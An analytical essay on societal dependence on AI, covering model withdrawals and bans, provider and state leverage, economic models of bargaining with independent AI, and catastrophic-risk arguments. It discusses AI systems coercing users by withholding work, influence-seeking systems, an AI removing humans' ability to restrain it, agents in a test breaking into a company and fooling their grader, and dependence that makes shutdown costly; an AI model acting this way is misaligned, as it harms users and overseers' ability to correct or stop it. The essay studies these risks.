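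On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). While the request was pending, the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude.

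### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Unlike the Pentagon, which had six months' notice, Anthropic's other customers had no notice when they lost two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model open to the general public, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a more limited group. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, as Biswas reported for the Indian news site Mint. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

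Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the government's order. The government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in cybersecurity, according to National Law Review (2026). Anthropic considered the problem narrow and called the order a misunderstanding. The suspension lasted about 18 days, during which Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

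There is little public evidence of how this affected customers. National Law Review warned that companies using Fable 5 might face interruptions and advised them to find every internal tool that relied on it. Some software switches automatically to a provider's newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. The article also said that moving to another model might require new testing and a review of promises to customers. These predictions are sensible, but they do not show how many companies stopped work or what it cost them.

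The losses were probably small. Anthropic had announced the models only days earlier, so few customers would have had time to redesign their work around them, and most could return to what they had used the week before. Security teams may have lost more because they had a particular use for Mythos 5, but Anthropic said the order did not affect the earlier Mythos models.

During the June suspension, a company that used only Anthropic's models could still fall back on another of them because the order named only two. It would have had no fallback if the order had covered all of Anthropic. Keeping an older model from the same provider protects a customer against the loss of one product, but not against a legal order, bankruptcy or technical failure that affects all of the provider's models.

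### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first time, on 7 August 2025, it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from most users' accounts without warning. Many users protested, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could have GPT-4o back. The company restored it within days. Altman later called it a mistake to remove models suddenly when people relied on them for their work, and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

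On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people. By then only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among them was higher.

GPT-5 and its successors did better than GPT-4o on most tests, and OpenAI said it had used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to make the newer models warmer and easier to customise. But some people wanted the old model's particular manner, and a more capable model can be a poor substitute for a companion.

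Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. She found two main kinds of loss. Some people had built the model into their work, and others had formed a bond with it and described losing a companion. She also found that being denied a choice did much to turn individual complaints into a collective protest. People who post in a campaign are likely to be more attached than most users, so the posts can't show how common such attachment was. They also can't show how long the distress lasted.

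Before the withdrawal, a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be more than a million people.

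The maker of the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play from it in February 2023. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that users who felt their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023. Some grieved as if someone had died, others were much less affected, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

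These studies show that losing an AI companion can hurt, but for most users they don't show a need vital enough to make the dependence hostage-like. The closest case is people who had few other relationships and kept using GPT-4o despite harm. Several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to a relative's suicide, which OpenAI disputes. Someone at risk might have been safer without the model, but losing it suddenly might also have distressed them, so a longer notice period could have helped even if retiring it was right.

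### A ban and some outages

The best measurements of a sudden loss of AI come from a smaller event, the blocking of ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

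The first analysis covered more than 8,000 users. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access to ChatGPT rather than adapting to its loss.

A later analysis by the same economists, with more than 36,000 users, found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the larger sample deserves more weight. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so its users had been programming without it the previous autumn.

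Outages are even shorter. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially for companies with recent news, which suggests that some investors had begun to use it to interpret announcements. But an investor can often wait a few hours without much harm, and trading less is not necessarily a loss. So although the finding is good evidence that people used ChatGPT, it only weakly supports the idea that they could not do without it.

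An outage can be much worse when the system matters more, as a failure in ordinary software showed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could check. The update put everyone who had installed it at risk at once, so a hospital's neighbours might have been in the same difficulty. An AI provider that serves many hospitals could cause a similar failure.

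### How much do these cases show?

The main withdrawals differed most in how much warning people had and in how much they had built around the system.

| System withdrawn | Notice | Main substitutes | Time to replace or restore | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months | ChatGPT, Grok and other models, after security approval | Just over seven months to replace | Rebuilt workflows and some work by hand; no measured total |
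| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | None | Older Claude models, other providers | Restored after about 18 days | No good measurements |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Restored within days | Disrupted work and distress among some users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Newer OpenAI models | Not restored | Renewed distress; duration unknown |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Almost none | Other AI tools, ways round the block | Restored after about four weeks | Mixed effects on programmers' output |

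In all five cases, people could still turn to other AI systems, so an easy exit means that another provider could do the work, not that people could do it without AI. The Pentagon now has several models, which makes it less dependent on any one company, but its dependence on AI as a whole will still grow if analysts give those models more of their work each year. Losing all its providers would then be harder, even though losing one would be easier than it was in 2026.

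The cases are also a biased sample. Governments and companies mostly withdrew systems when they thought that they, or their customers, could cope. The Pentagon chose to give up Claude, but might have kept it if it had expected the change to take five years. Organisations that find leaving too difficult or expensive keep their systems, so they don't appear among these cases.

Later cases cannot be predicted from these early ones, because most of the people involved had worked without AI a few years before, and some still knew the old methods. The Pentagon used Claude largely to summarise and search, on top of software that predated it. A withdrawal in 2035 could involve agents that run whole departments and staff who have never done the work themselves. It could also be easier, if by then models are more interchangeable and regulators require tested fallbacks.

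## Who gains power when others cannot do without an AI system?

A hospital that relies on software whose maker has gone bankrupt is in serious trouble, but nobody can use its dependence to make demands of it. Emerson set one party's power equal to the other's dependence, which assumes that the first party can exploit that dependence. To do so, it must be able to threaten to withdraw the system, carry out the threat, and hold back if the user gives in. AI providers can do this, and so can governments with authority over them. It is much less certain whether an AI system could ever do it, but researchers have begun to model what would happen if one did.

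### What can a provider demand?

A provider can charge more, up to what a customer would lose by switching. It could also insist that customers let it train on their data, sign longer contracts or buy its other products.

Most customers have little protection in their contracts. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in a legal article on Mondaq, allow the company to suspend a service if providing it becomes illegal or materially more expensive, without having to compensate customers for their losses. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, but buyers of standard services will find this difficult.

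Competition is the main limit on a provider's power. A provider that cut off one customer to extract money would give all its other customers a reason to arrange a second supplier.

The provider's need for money also limits its power. Mukunda's *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers* cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI lost about $21 billion from its operations in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion. It also had $1.4 trillion of computing commitments over eight years. A company in that position can hardly afford to lose customers, so a threat to cut them off is not very believable. A threat to raise prices is more believable, because higher prices bring in money from customers who can't leave. If several providers were losing money, they might raise prices at about the same time, and competition would then protect customers less.

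Some customers are also stronger than their providers. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic for refusing its terms, which no insurer could do.

### Are AI companies too important to fail?

An AI provider can gain leverage over a government if the provider's collapse would hurt many people. In the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued banks they considered too big to fail, because their collapse would have damaged the whole economy. A company that expects a rescue can take bigger risks and borrow more cheaply, since its lenders expect taxpayers to cover some of the losses.

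In early November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for the company's data centres. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) quotes her as saying this would "really drop the cost of the financing". She soon withdrew the suggestion. Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout because the country had at least five major companies building frontier models. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote. Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres.

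OpenAI had nonetheless asked for public support in other forms. The office of Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed a March 2025 letter that sought tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and a request that October to extend a semiconductor tax credit to the wider AI supply chain. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) reports that Warren had already questioned the White House about such support. Her letter raised the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that "the government has no choice but to step in with public funds".

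Sacks argues that customers of a failed company would have a fallback. His argument is fairly strong if one company fails through its own mistakes, although moving to another provider can take months, as it did at the Pentagon. It is weaker if several companies fail together. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals in which companies invested in their own customers, who then borrowed to buy more computing. The deals involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt. A fall in demand could therefore hurt suppliers, lenders and AI companies at once.

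In 2026 the debate turned to public ownership. In June President Trump told reporters that he wanted to give Americans "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By then, OpenAI and the government had been discussing a public stake for more than a year. Altman later offered 5% of OpenAI, a stake worth $42.6 billion at the company's last valuation. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would take half the shares of the largest AI companies. Wheeler (2025) had asked in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* what the public should expect in return for its support, and a stake is one possible answer.

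The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that a government that owns part of a company has a reason to rescue it. Mukunda adds that the government would also regulate the company and decide which models it could release, while voters watched the share price.

By the autumn, bailouts had opponents on both the left and the right. Progressive House Democrats drafted a resolution that would deny AI companies rescue money and instead help people harmed by a crash, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Horowitz made a conservative case against a rescue. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argued that governments can also bail companies out covertly, through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They counted a bill the Senate had just passed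 as a bailout of this kind. Their definition also covers much ordinary industrial policy, and the bill did not commit taxpayers to rescuing anyone.

Most of this debate concerns debts and share prices, which can threaten an economy even if nobody needs the product. Users who depend on an AI system need the service to continue, and a government can sometimes ensure that without saving the company's owners. When the British energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, the government paid to keep it running under an administrator until another company took over its customers. If a government could do the same with an AI provider, the provider would gain much less leverage from its users' dependence.

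### How do states use other countries' dependence?

A state with authority over a provider can use the provider's foreign customers as leverage in disputes unrelated to AI. It could press those customers' governments to join its sanctions, change a tax or drop a trade complaint.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks such as finance and the internet often concentrate power rather than spreading it. New members gain most by joining whatever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic, much as an early lead can decide the outcome in Arthur's model. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they called the chokepoint effect.

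One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian organisation whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. The United States had pressed for this, but the European Union had the legal authority to require it. To use a hub like SWIFT in this way, a state therefore also needs suitable laws and institutions, or allies who have them.

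AI providers could serve both purposes. They handle their customers' questions and documents, which a government might order them to hand over. The US directive of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, is an example of the chokepoint effect. The government asked nothing of the foreigners in return for restoring access, so the directive was not coercion. It was also badly suited to coercion, because a state that wants concessions has to be able to spare those who comply, and even American users lost the models.

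Foreign users are better protected if several countries offer good models. A threat also tends to work less well after a state has used it, because others start looking for alternatives.

Many governments describe their efforts to find such alternatives as technological sovereignty. Jakob Edler and colleagues at Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, defined this in 2020 as a state's ability to provide the technologies it considers critical, or to obtain them from elsewhere without one-sided dependence. A country can import a great deal and still meet this definition if it has several suppliers or if its supplier needs something from it in return.

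The International Criminal Court has tried to reduce its dependence on Microsoft, an American company. The United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor in February 2025, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. In October 2025, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package.

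Advanced AI is harder to replace than office software because it depends on more layers of technology. A European company can train its own model and still need chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. Keeping the computers at home does not necessarily help, because according to Mondaq, a foreign provider can still switch off a service that runs in a British data centre. An open-weight model on a country's own computers is safer, although the country will eventually need new chips.

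Technological sovereignty can also give a government more power over its own citizens. One British member of parliament proposed letting the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or the data centre running it, if the system seemed compromised and likely to cause large-scale disruption or endanger life. That could be a sensible safety measure, but a company that switched from a foreign provider to a British one would depend on the British government's restraint instead of a foreign government's.

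### When does mutual dependence support cooperation?

Dependence can help both sides if each has something to lose. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared some business arrangements to exchanging hostages to secure a treaty. A company may refuse to make a specialised investment for a customer who could later cancel. The customer can reassure the company by pledging something valuable that it would forfeit by cancelling.

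Suppose a provider spends £8 million adapting a model to a hospital's records, and no other customer can use the result. Running the system will cost another £2 million, and the hospital has agreed to pay £10 million for it. The hospital then finds the system is worth only £6 million to it and cancels. The provider loses its £8 million, and the system goes unused even though it is worth £4 million more to the hospital than it would cost to run.

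If the hospital had put up a bond of £8 million, cancelling would cost it £8 million and going ahead would cost it £4 million, so it would go ahead. If the system turned out to be worth only £1 million, the hospital would still cancel, which makes sense because running the system would cost more than that. The bond therefore prevents only wasteful cancellations, and it makes the provider willing to invest.

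The bond could also tempt the provider to provoke a cancellation. The provider makes £8 million after running costs if the hospital goes ahead, and collects £8 million if it cancels, so it might try this if it could gain even slightly more from a cancellation. Williamson's answer was that a king with two daughters he loves equally should offer the less beautiful one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. The best hostage is something the giver would hate to lose but the holder has little use for. With such a bond, however, an honest provider gets little compensation if the hospital does cancel.

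States can also hold each other's interests hostage. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers use in motors, electronics and weapons. Within weeks, after each had shown that it could seriously harm the other, China and the United States agreed to suspend several of their newest trade restrictions for a year.

Such arrangements become one-sided when one party would lose more by leaving than it once did, while the other would lose less. When the hospital signs its contract, it still has staff who can work without the system, and the provider has just spent £8 million. Five years later, those staff have left, and the provider has earned its money back from the hospital and a thousand other customers. Neither side has broken a promise, but the hospital now has much more to lose if the contract ends. The customers could still bankrupt the provider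 by leaving together, but one hospital can't make that threat alone.

### Could people bargain with an AI system?

The same reasoning could apply to AI systems if they developed goals of their own. Mohseni (2026) asks in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* whether people could then rely on AI needing them. If AI remains a tool, the other party in the relationship is whoever controls it.

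In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. People with a share x have a level of wellbeing equal to

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people can be as well off as before with a quarter of them. In general, they need a share of 1/s, which Mohseni calls x_h.

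The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its potential output that it could produce without people. An AI that cared nothing for people would give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to keep their cooperation. People can therefore stay as well off as before only if

x_h < 1 − θ

In the example, the AI must therefore be less than 75% independent. The condition is stricter if people need more than x_h to keep supplying what the AI uses.

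This condition does not include the AI's capability. A far more capable AI that still needed people would have as much reason to share with them. Mohseni reaches a pessimistic conclusion by also assuming that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. This assumption is plausible if machines learn to do all human work and robots can make chips without help. Mohseni acknowledges that it could fail if new kinds of work for people keep appearing.

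People also have leverage if they can damage the AI's output when bargaining fails. If γ is that damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce, the condition becomes

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

If an AI were 90% independent of people, and people needed a quarter of the resources, they would have to be able to destroy more than 15% of its output to restrain it. Mohseni assumes that destroying this share gets harder as output grows. An AI restrained only by such a threat would do better without people, so it would have a reason to remove the threat.

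Being needed doesn't guarantee people a good deal, either. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is more. If they need a tenth of the resources to keep working, and failed bargaining would leave them with half the wellbeing they had before AI, they would end up with about half their earlier wellbeing, even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

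Some people would also have more leverage than others. If the AI can buy what it needs from several interchangeable groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. But a small group that controlled the chip supply could do well long after everyone else had lost leverage. Mohseni shares this concern with writers on gradual disempowerment.

In the model, the alternative to leverage is alignment, the weight the AI gives to people's wellbeing. Mohseni finds that an independent AI would need almost perfect alignment as its capability grew, but only if it also always had a use for more resources. An AI that eventually had enough could leave people a good life while giving up little.

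### Could people withhold what a superintelligence wants?

Thompson (2026) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, first posted in November 2025. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips and doesn't care about people, who produce the zinc. It could trade for the zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by doing so than by putting up with it, the superintelligence trades. If it is too strong to punish but people can flee to a rival, it takes less so that they will stay.

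If people are trapped, their safety depends on how patient the superintelligence is. Suppose that taking everything yields 100 units of zinc this year but only 20 in each later year, because people no longer have much reason to produce. Taking a moderate amount yields 60 every year. The moderate amount is better for the superintelligence if it values zinc next year more than half as much as zinc now. Thompson expects a machine that could live indefinitely to be patient, and warns that training AI to care only about the short term could backfire.

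In Thompson's bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take zinc, so it has no reason to protect later production. People respond by producing only what they need to survive and offering to make more if the superintelligence pays in advance. In effect, they hold their future production hostage. Suppose the extra zinc would be worth 50 units to the superintelligence on delivery, and the superintelligence could gain 30 by ignoring people and doing something else. The superintelligence pays as long as waiting reduces the value of the zinc by no more than 40%.

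All of these bargains assume that the superintelligence wants something people produce. Thompson argues that it might leave zinc production to people even if it could make zinc better itself, because its computing power would be more useful elsewhere. Human work could therefore have some value, but Mohseni points out that it would also have to be worth more than the resources people use. Withholding production further requires people to act together, and Thompson's model of this case leaves out any way for the superintelligence to force them to work.

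Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Thompson asks whether people would escape complete ruin, while Mohseni asks whether they would be at least as well off as before AI. A superintelligence that taxed people heavily forever would pass Thompson's test and could easily fail Mohseni's.

Both papers consider promises as a partial solution. Thompson notes that rulers sometimes limit their own powers so that their subjects will invest more, and suggests that a superintelligence might do the same. Mohseni argues that people should secure any such commitment while they can still halt the AI's development, because their bargaining position would be weaker later. In Williamson's terms, the AI's commitment and people's ability to halt its development would each serve as a hostage.

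### Dependence without bargaining

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how dependence could favour helpful AI even if no AI system bargained or planned. In the model, the kinds of AI that produce the most copies become the most common. A system can spend its resources on copying itself, or give up a fraction c of them to help people. In each generation, a shared failure hits every copy of a system with probability p. People then repair some of the copies, favouring those that have helped them.

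If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that spreads best is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Here s is the chance that people repair a helpful copy, 1 − s is the chance that they repair an unhelpful one, and a is the AI's ability to repair itself as a fraction of people's ability to repair it.

This share is 20% for AI that cannot repair itself, assuming that failures have a probability of 2%, helping takes 10% of resources and people never misjudge a system. It falls to about 10% if the AI has a tenth of people's ability to repair it, and to zero at about a fifth. Mistakes by people have a similar effect. Even if the AI cannot repair itself, helpful behaviour disappears unless s is above about 86%.

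The result therefore depends on two assumptions: people repair mostly the systems that help them, and those systems cannot easily repair themselves. Lo and Zhao explain how each could fail. The first could fail because checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and people who leave it to others still share the benefits. The second could fail because AI systems that invest in repairing themselves may outgrow the others.

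Complete dependence also protects people in the model, because AI that cannot repair itself can't drive them to extinction, even if it helps them too little. As the human population falls, people make fewer repairs, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. Of the three papers, this one comes closest to the idea that AI would spare people because it needs them, although the human population could still fall a long way.

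Selection may be too slow to matter much. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after people give up control of AI, systems typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to the mix of behaviour that selection favoured. Companies' decisions about what to train and sell would probably have larger effects long before then. Lo and Zhao also describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

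None of the three papers shows that an AI system could make a threat and carry it out. To exploit the hospital's dependence, a system would have to recognise that the hospital couldn't replace it, make a demand, stop working despite its provider's efforts to restart it, and start again once the hospital agreed. Lo and Zhao mention that about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in 2026. This suggests that many agents can act together against an outside organisation. But the agents broke into computers rather than withholding work that anyone needed, and in Lo and Zhao's account they spent much of their effort on understanding or fooling the system that graded them.

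## How does dependence enter arguments about catastrophic risk from AI?

Dependence on AI could contribute to a catastrophe even if no AI system ever bargained or made a threat. People might keep a dangerous system running because stopping it would also be a disaster. Novelists described this kind of trap long before anyone built AI, and AI safety researchers have since worked out how it might happen.

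### Early versions of the argument

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar argues that machines are developing so fast that they will end up ruling people. He would like to destroy them all but thinks it is too late, because people who lost every machine and the knowledge of how to make more would be extinct within six weeks. He therefore proposes to destroy only the machines people can spare, and his country gets rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years. The scholar also sees some hope, suggesting that machines might treat people kindly because they would depend on people to feed and repair them. Mohseni and Lo and Zhao later modelled much the same idea.

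E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) comes closer to hostage-like dependence. People live in underground cells, where the Machine supplies their food, air and conversation. The authorities abolish the respirators needed for visits to the surface, and few people object because few want to go. By then nobody alive understands the whole Machine. When faults appear, people complain at first and then get used to them. One character comes to hear the sighs that spoil her music as part of the tune. Later the repair equipment breaks down too. Officials ask the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, although it is in France. The Machine then stops, and the people in the cells die.

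In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in before it has finished. His example was a machine that plans a war by learning from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win by those rules and sacrifice the country.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. It quoted Ted Kaczynski, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign. Kaczynski argued that people would accept more and more of the machines' decisions because those decisions worked better than their own, so machines would gain power without a deliberate handover or a revolt. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and they could not switch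 the machines off because "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy condemned the killings but thought that the reasoning deserved an answer.

Kaczynski's argument leaves out gradual replacement, as did the ambulance managers when they compared staying only with leaving overnight. Switching everything off at once might be suicidal even if replacing it over twenty years would only be expensive.

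### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described two forms an AI catastrophe could take. He thought it would probably differ from the usual story, in which one powerful system suddenly takes over.

In the first scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes. Goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime, lose out. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and a country that slows down falls behind the others. People gradually lose influence over where society is going.

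The second form is more sudden. Developers train AI systems by selecting those that perform well. A system that sought influence would also perform well, because good performance would earn it more influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that training would do so by default. At first the systems would do useful work. A few might fail badly, but fixing the underlying problem could be expensive, and people might wait for a clear warning before acting. If people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that served as that warning.

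In Christiano's scenario, society eventually becomes unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well, because their position after a collapse would matter more to them than the trust of existing institutions. Christiano expected the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would make some systems fail, creating conditions that other systems had not encountered in training, and frightened people would make mistakes too.

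Failures are much harder to survive when they happen together. Suppose ten neighbouring ambulance services each use an AI system that fails on one day in a hundred. If the systems fail independently, five or more will fail on the same day about once in 40 million days. If all ten services use the same model and the fault lies in the model, they will all fail together on one day in a hundred. Each service's system fails equally often in both cases, but in the second the service cannot borrow dispatchers from its neighbours.

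The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 also disabled many computers at once, but technicians could repair them by hand, and most were working again within about a week. Christiano's scenario is worse because people could no longer manage by themselves, and because the systems that caused the collapse would remain and still seek influence. He thought people could hardly withstand this without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. He also warned that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

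Christiano also described a quieter ending. As armies, police forces and government offices automate, their leaders' control comes to depend on a complicated system. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The general's attempts to respond go through the same system and also fail. The leaders lose control without any visible disaster because they keep their formal authority.

### Gradual disempowerment

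The sudden collapse Christiano describes requires AI systems that seek influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if AI systems never set out to take power.

The argument starts from institutions' dependence on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, so both have to serve people reasonably well. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose most of that income and have less to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

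People would still need companies and governments just as much. The dependence would become one-sided, as it did for the hospital whose provider had found a thousand other customers, but it would affect a whole society. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

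Competitive pressure drives much of this dependence, as it does in other accounts of AI adoption. Kulveit and colleagues add "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, before AI can do the work. The human skills that serve as a fallback could therefore start to disappear before the technology is ready, and would still be missing if it proved disappointing.

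Institutions have reasons to serve people besides needing their work. Retired people vote, own property and receive pensions. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was one before it found oil, and many other oil-rich states are not democracies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that such protections may not last, because companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They also believe that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. Their mechanism makes sense, but the figures they cite do not yet show it happening, since labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for more than a century.

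### The argument in five premises

These accounts differ in detail, but most of what they have to do with dependence fits into one argument:

1. People hand vital functions over to AI systems.
2. The exit cost rises until a shutdown would itself be a disaster.
3. People therefore tolerate warning signs that they would once have acted on.
4. Some of the systems are seriously harmful, or become so.
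5. The harm becomes irreversible before people stop it.

Gradual disempowerment fits least neatly, because there the harm is the loss of influence itself and no single system has to malfunction.

The argument requires all five premises to be true, so modest doubts about each can make the whole argument unlikely to hold. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, and a catastrophe could also result from causes unrelated to dependence.

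### Will people hand over vital functions?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, even if its capabilities improve quickly, because they have to redesign their work before they benefit. With earlier technologies, this took decades. Factories, for example, needed about forty years to get large gains from electricity because they had to change their layout and how they organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

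They also expect people to stay in control. As AI takes over tasks, more human work would be deciding what AI should do and checking that it does so. People already use access limits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs to supervise many machines that are faster or stronger than they are.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to discover faults while they still have a fallback. Their claim is about adoption, so rapid progress in AI since 2025 does not refute it. The Pentagon is a better counterexample, because it went from first using Claude to relying on it in a war within about two years.

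Slow adoption can also end in deep dependence, as it did with electricity. A good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a system will behave in rare emergencies, which is when Christiano expects the failure. The record may even lead people to drop their fallback, because a fallback seems unnecessary after a system has worked well for ten years.

### Is AI different from other things people cannot switch off?

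Civilisation already depends on systems it cannot switch off. By common estimates, farmers could feed only about half of the world's people without synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Ending its production tomorrow would be a catastrophe, but few people think the dependence is leading to one. The sensible response is to keep the supply reliable, and perhaps dependence on AI calls for the same response.

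Most of these systems, such as fertiliser supply, can do nothing worse than fail. Like Horizon, an AI system that approves loans, chooses targets or ranks emergency calls can also do harm while it is running, in ways that its users find hard to see.

Fossil fuels are a harder example for critics of the argument to dismiss. They came to supply vital functions, giving them up became very expensive, and people kept burning them through decades of warnings about the climate. Some of the harm is permanent, though civilisation has so far survived it. However, solar power and batteries have become much cheaper, and many countries have begun to phase out fossil fuels gradually. This shows that people can knowingly keep using something harmful because they need it, but also that giving it up can become easier with time.

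### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Suppose that shutting down a system costs C for certain and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Leaving the system on has an average cost of pL. A shutdown therefore pays only if pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

With L at 1,000 and C at 10, people should shut the system down if they think the chance of the loss is above 1%. If dependence raises C to 400, the chance has to be above 40%. A warning of a 20% chance justifies a shutdown in the first case but not in the second, though the danger is the same. If C reached 1,000, no warning could justify a shutdown. Kaczynski's claim that switching the machines off would amount to suicide describes roughly this case.

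Danger and dependence may also grow together. Suppose the probability of the loss rises from 8% to 20% and then 35% over three years as the system becomes more capable, while C rises from 100 to 250 and then 400. A shutdown is not justified in any year, because the probability needed to justify it also rises, from 10% to 25% and then 40%. Someone who foresaw this in the first year would have shut the system down at once, since losing 100 is better than facing an average loss of 350 two years later.

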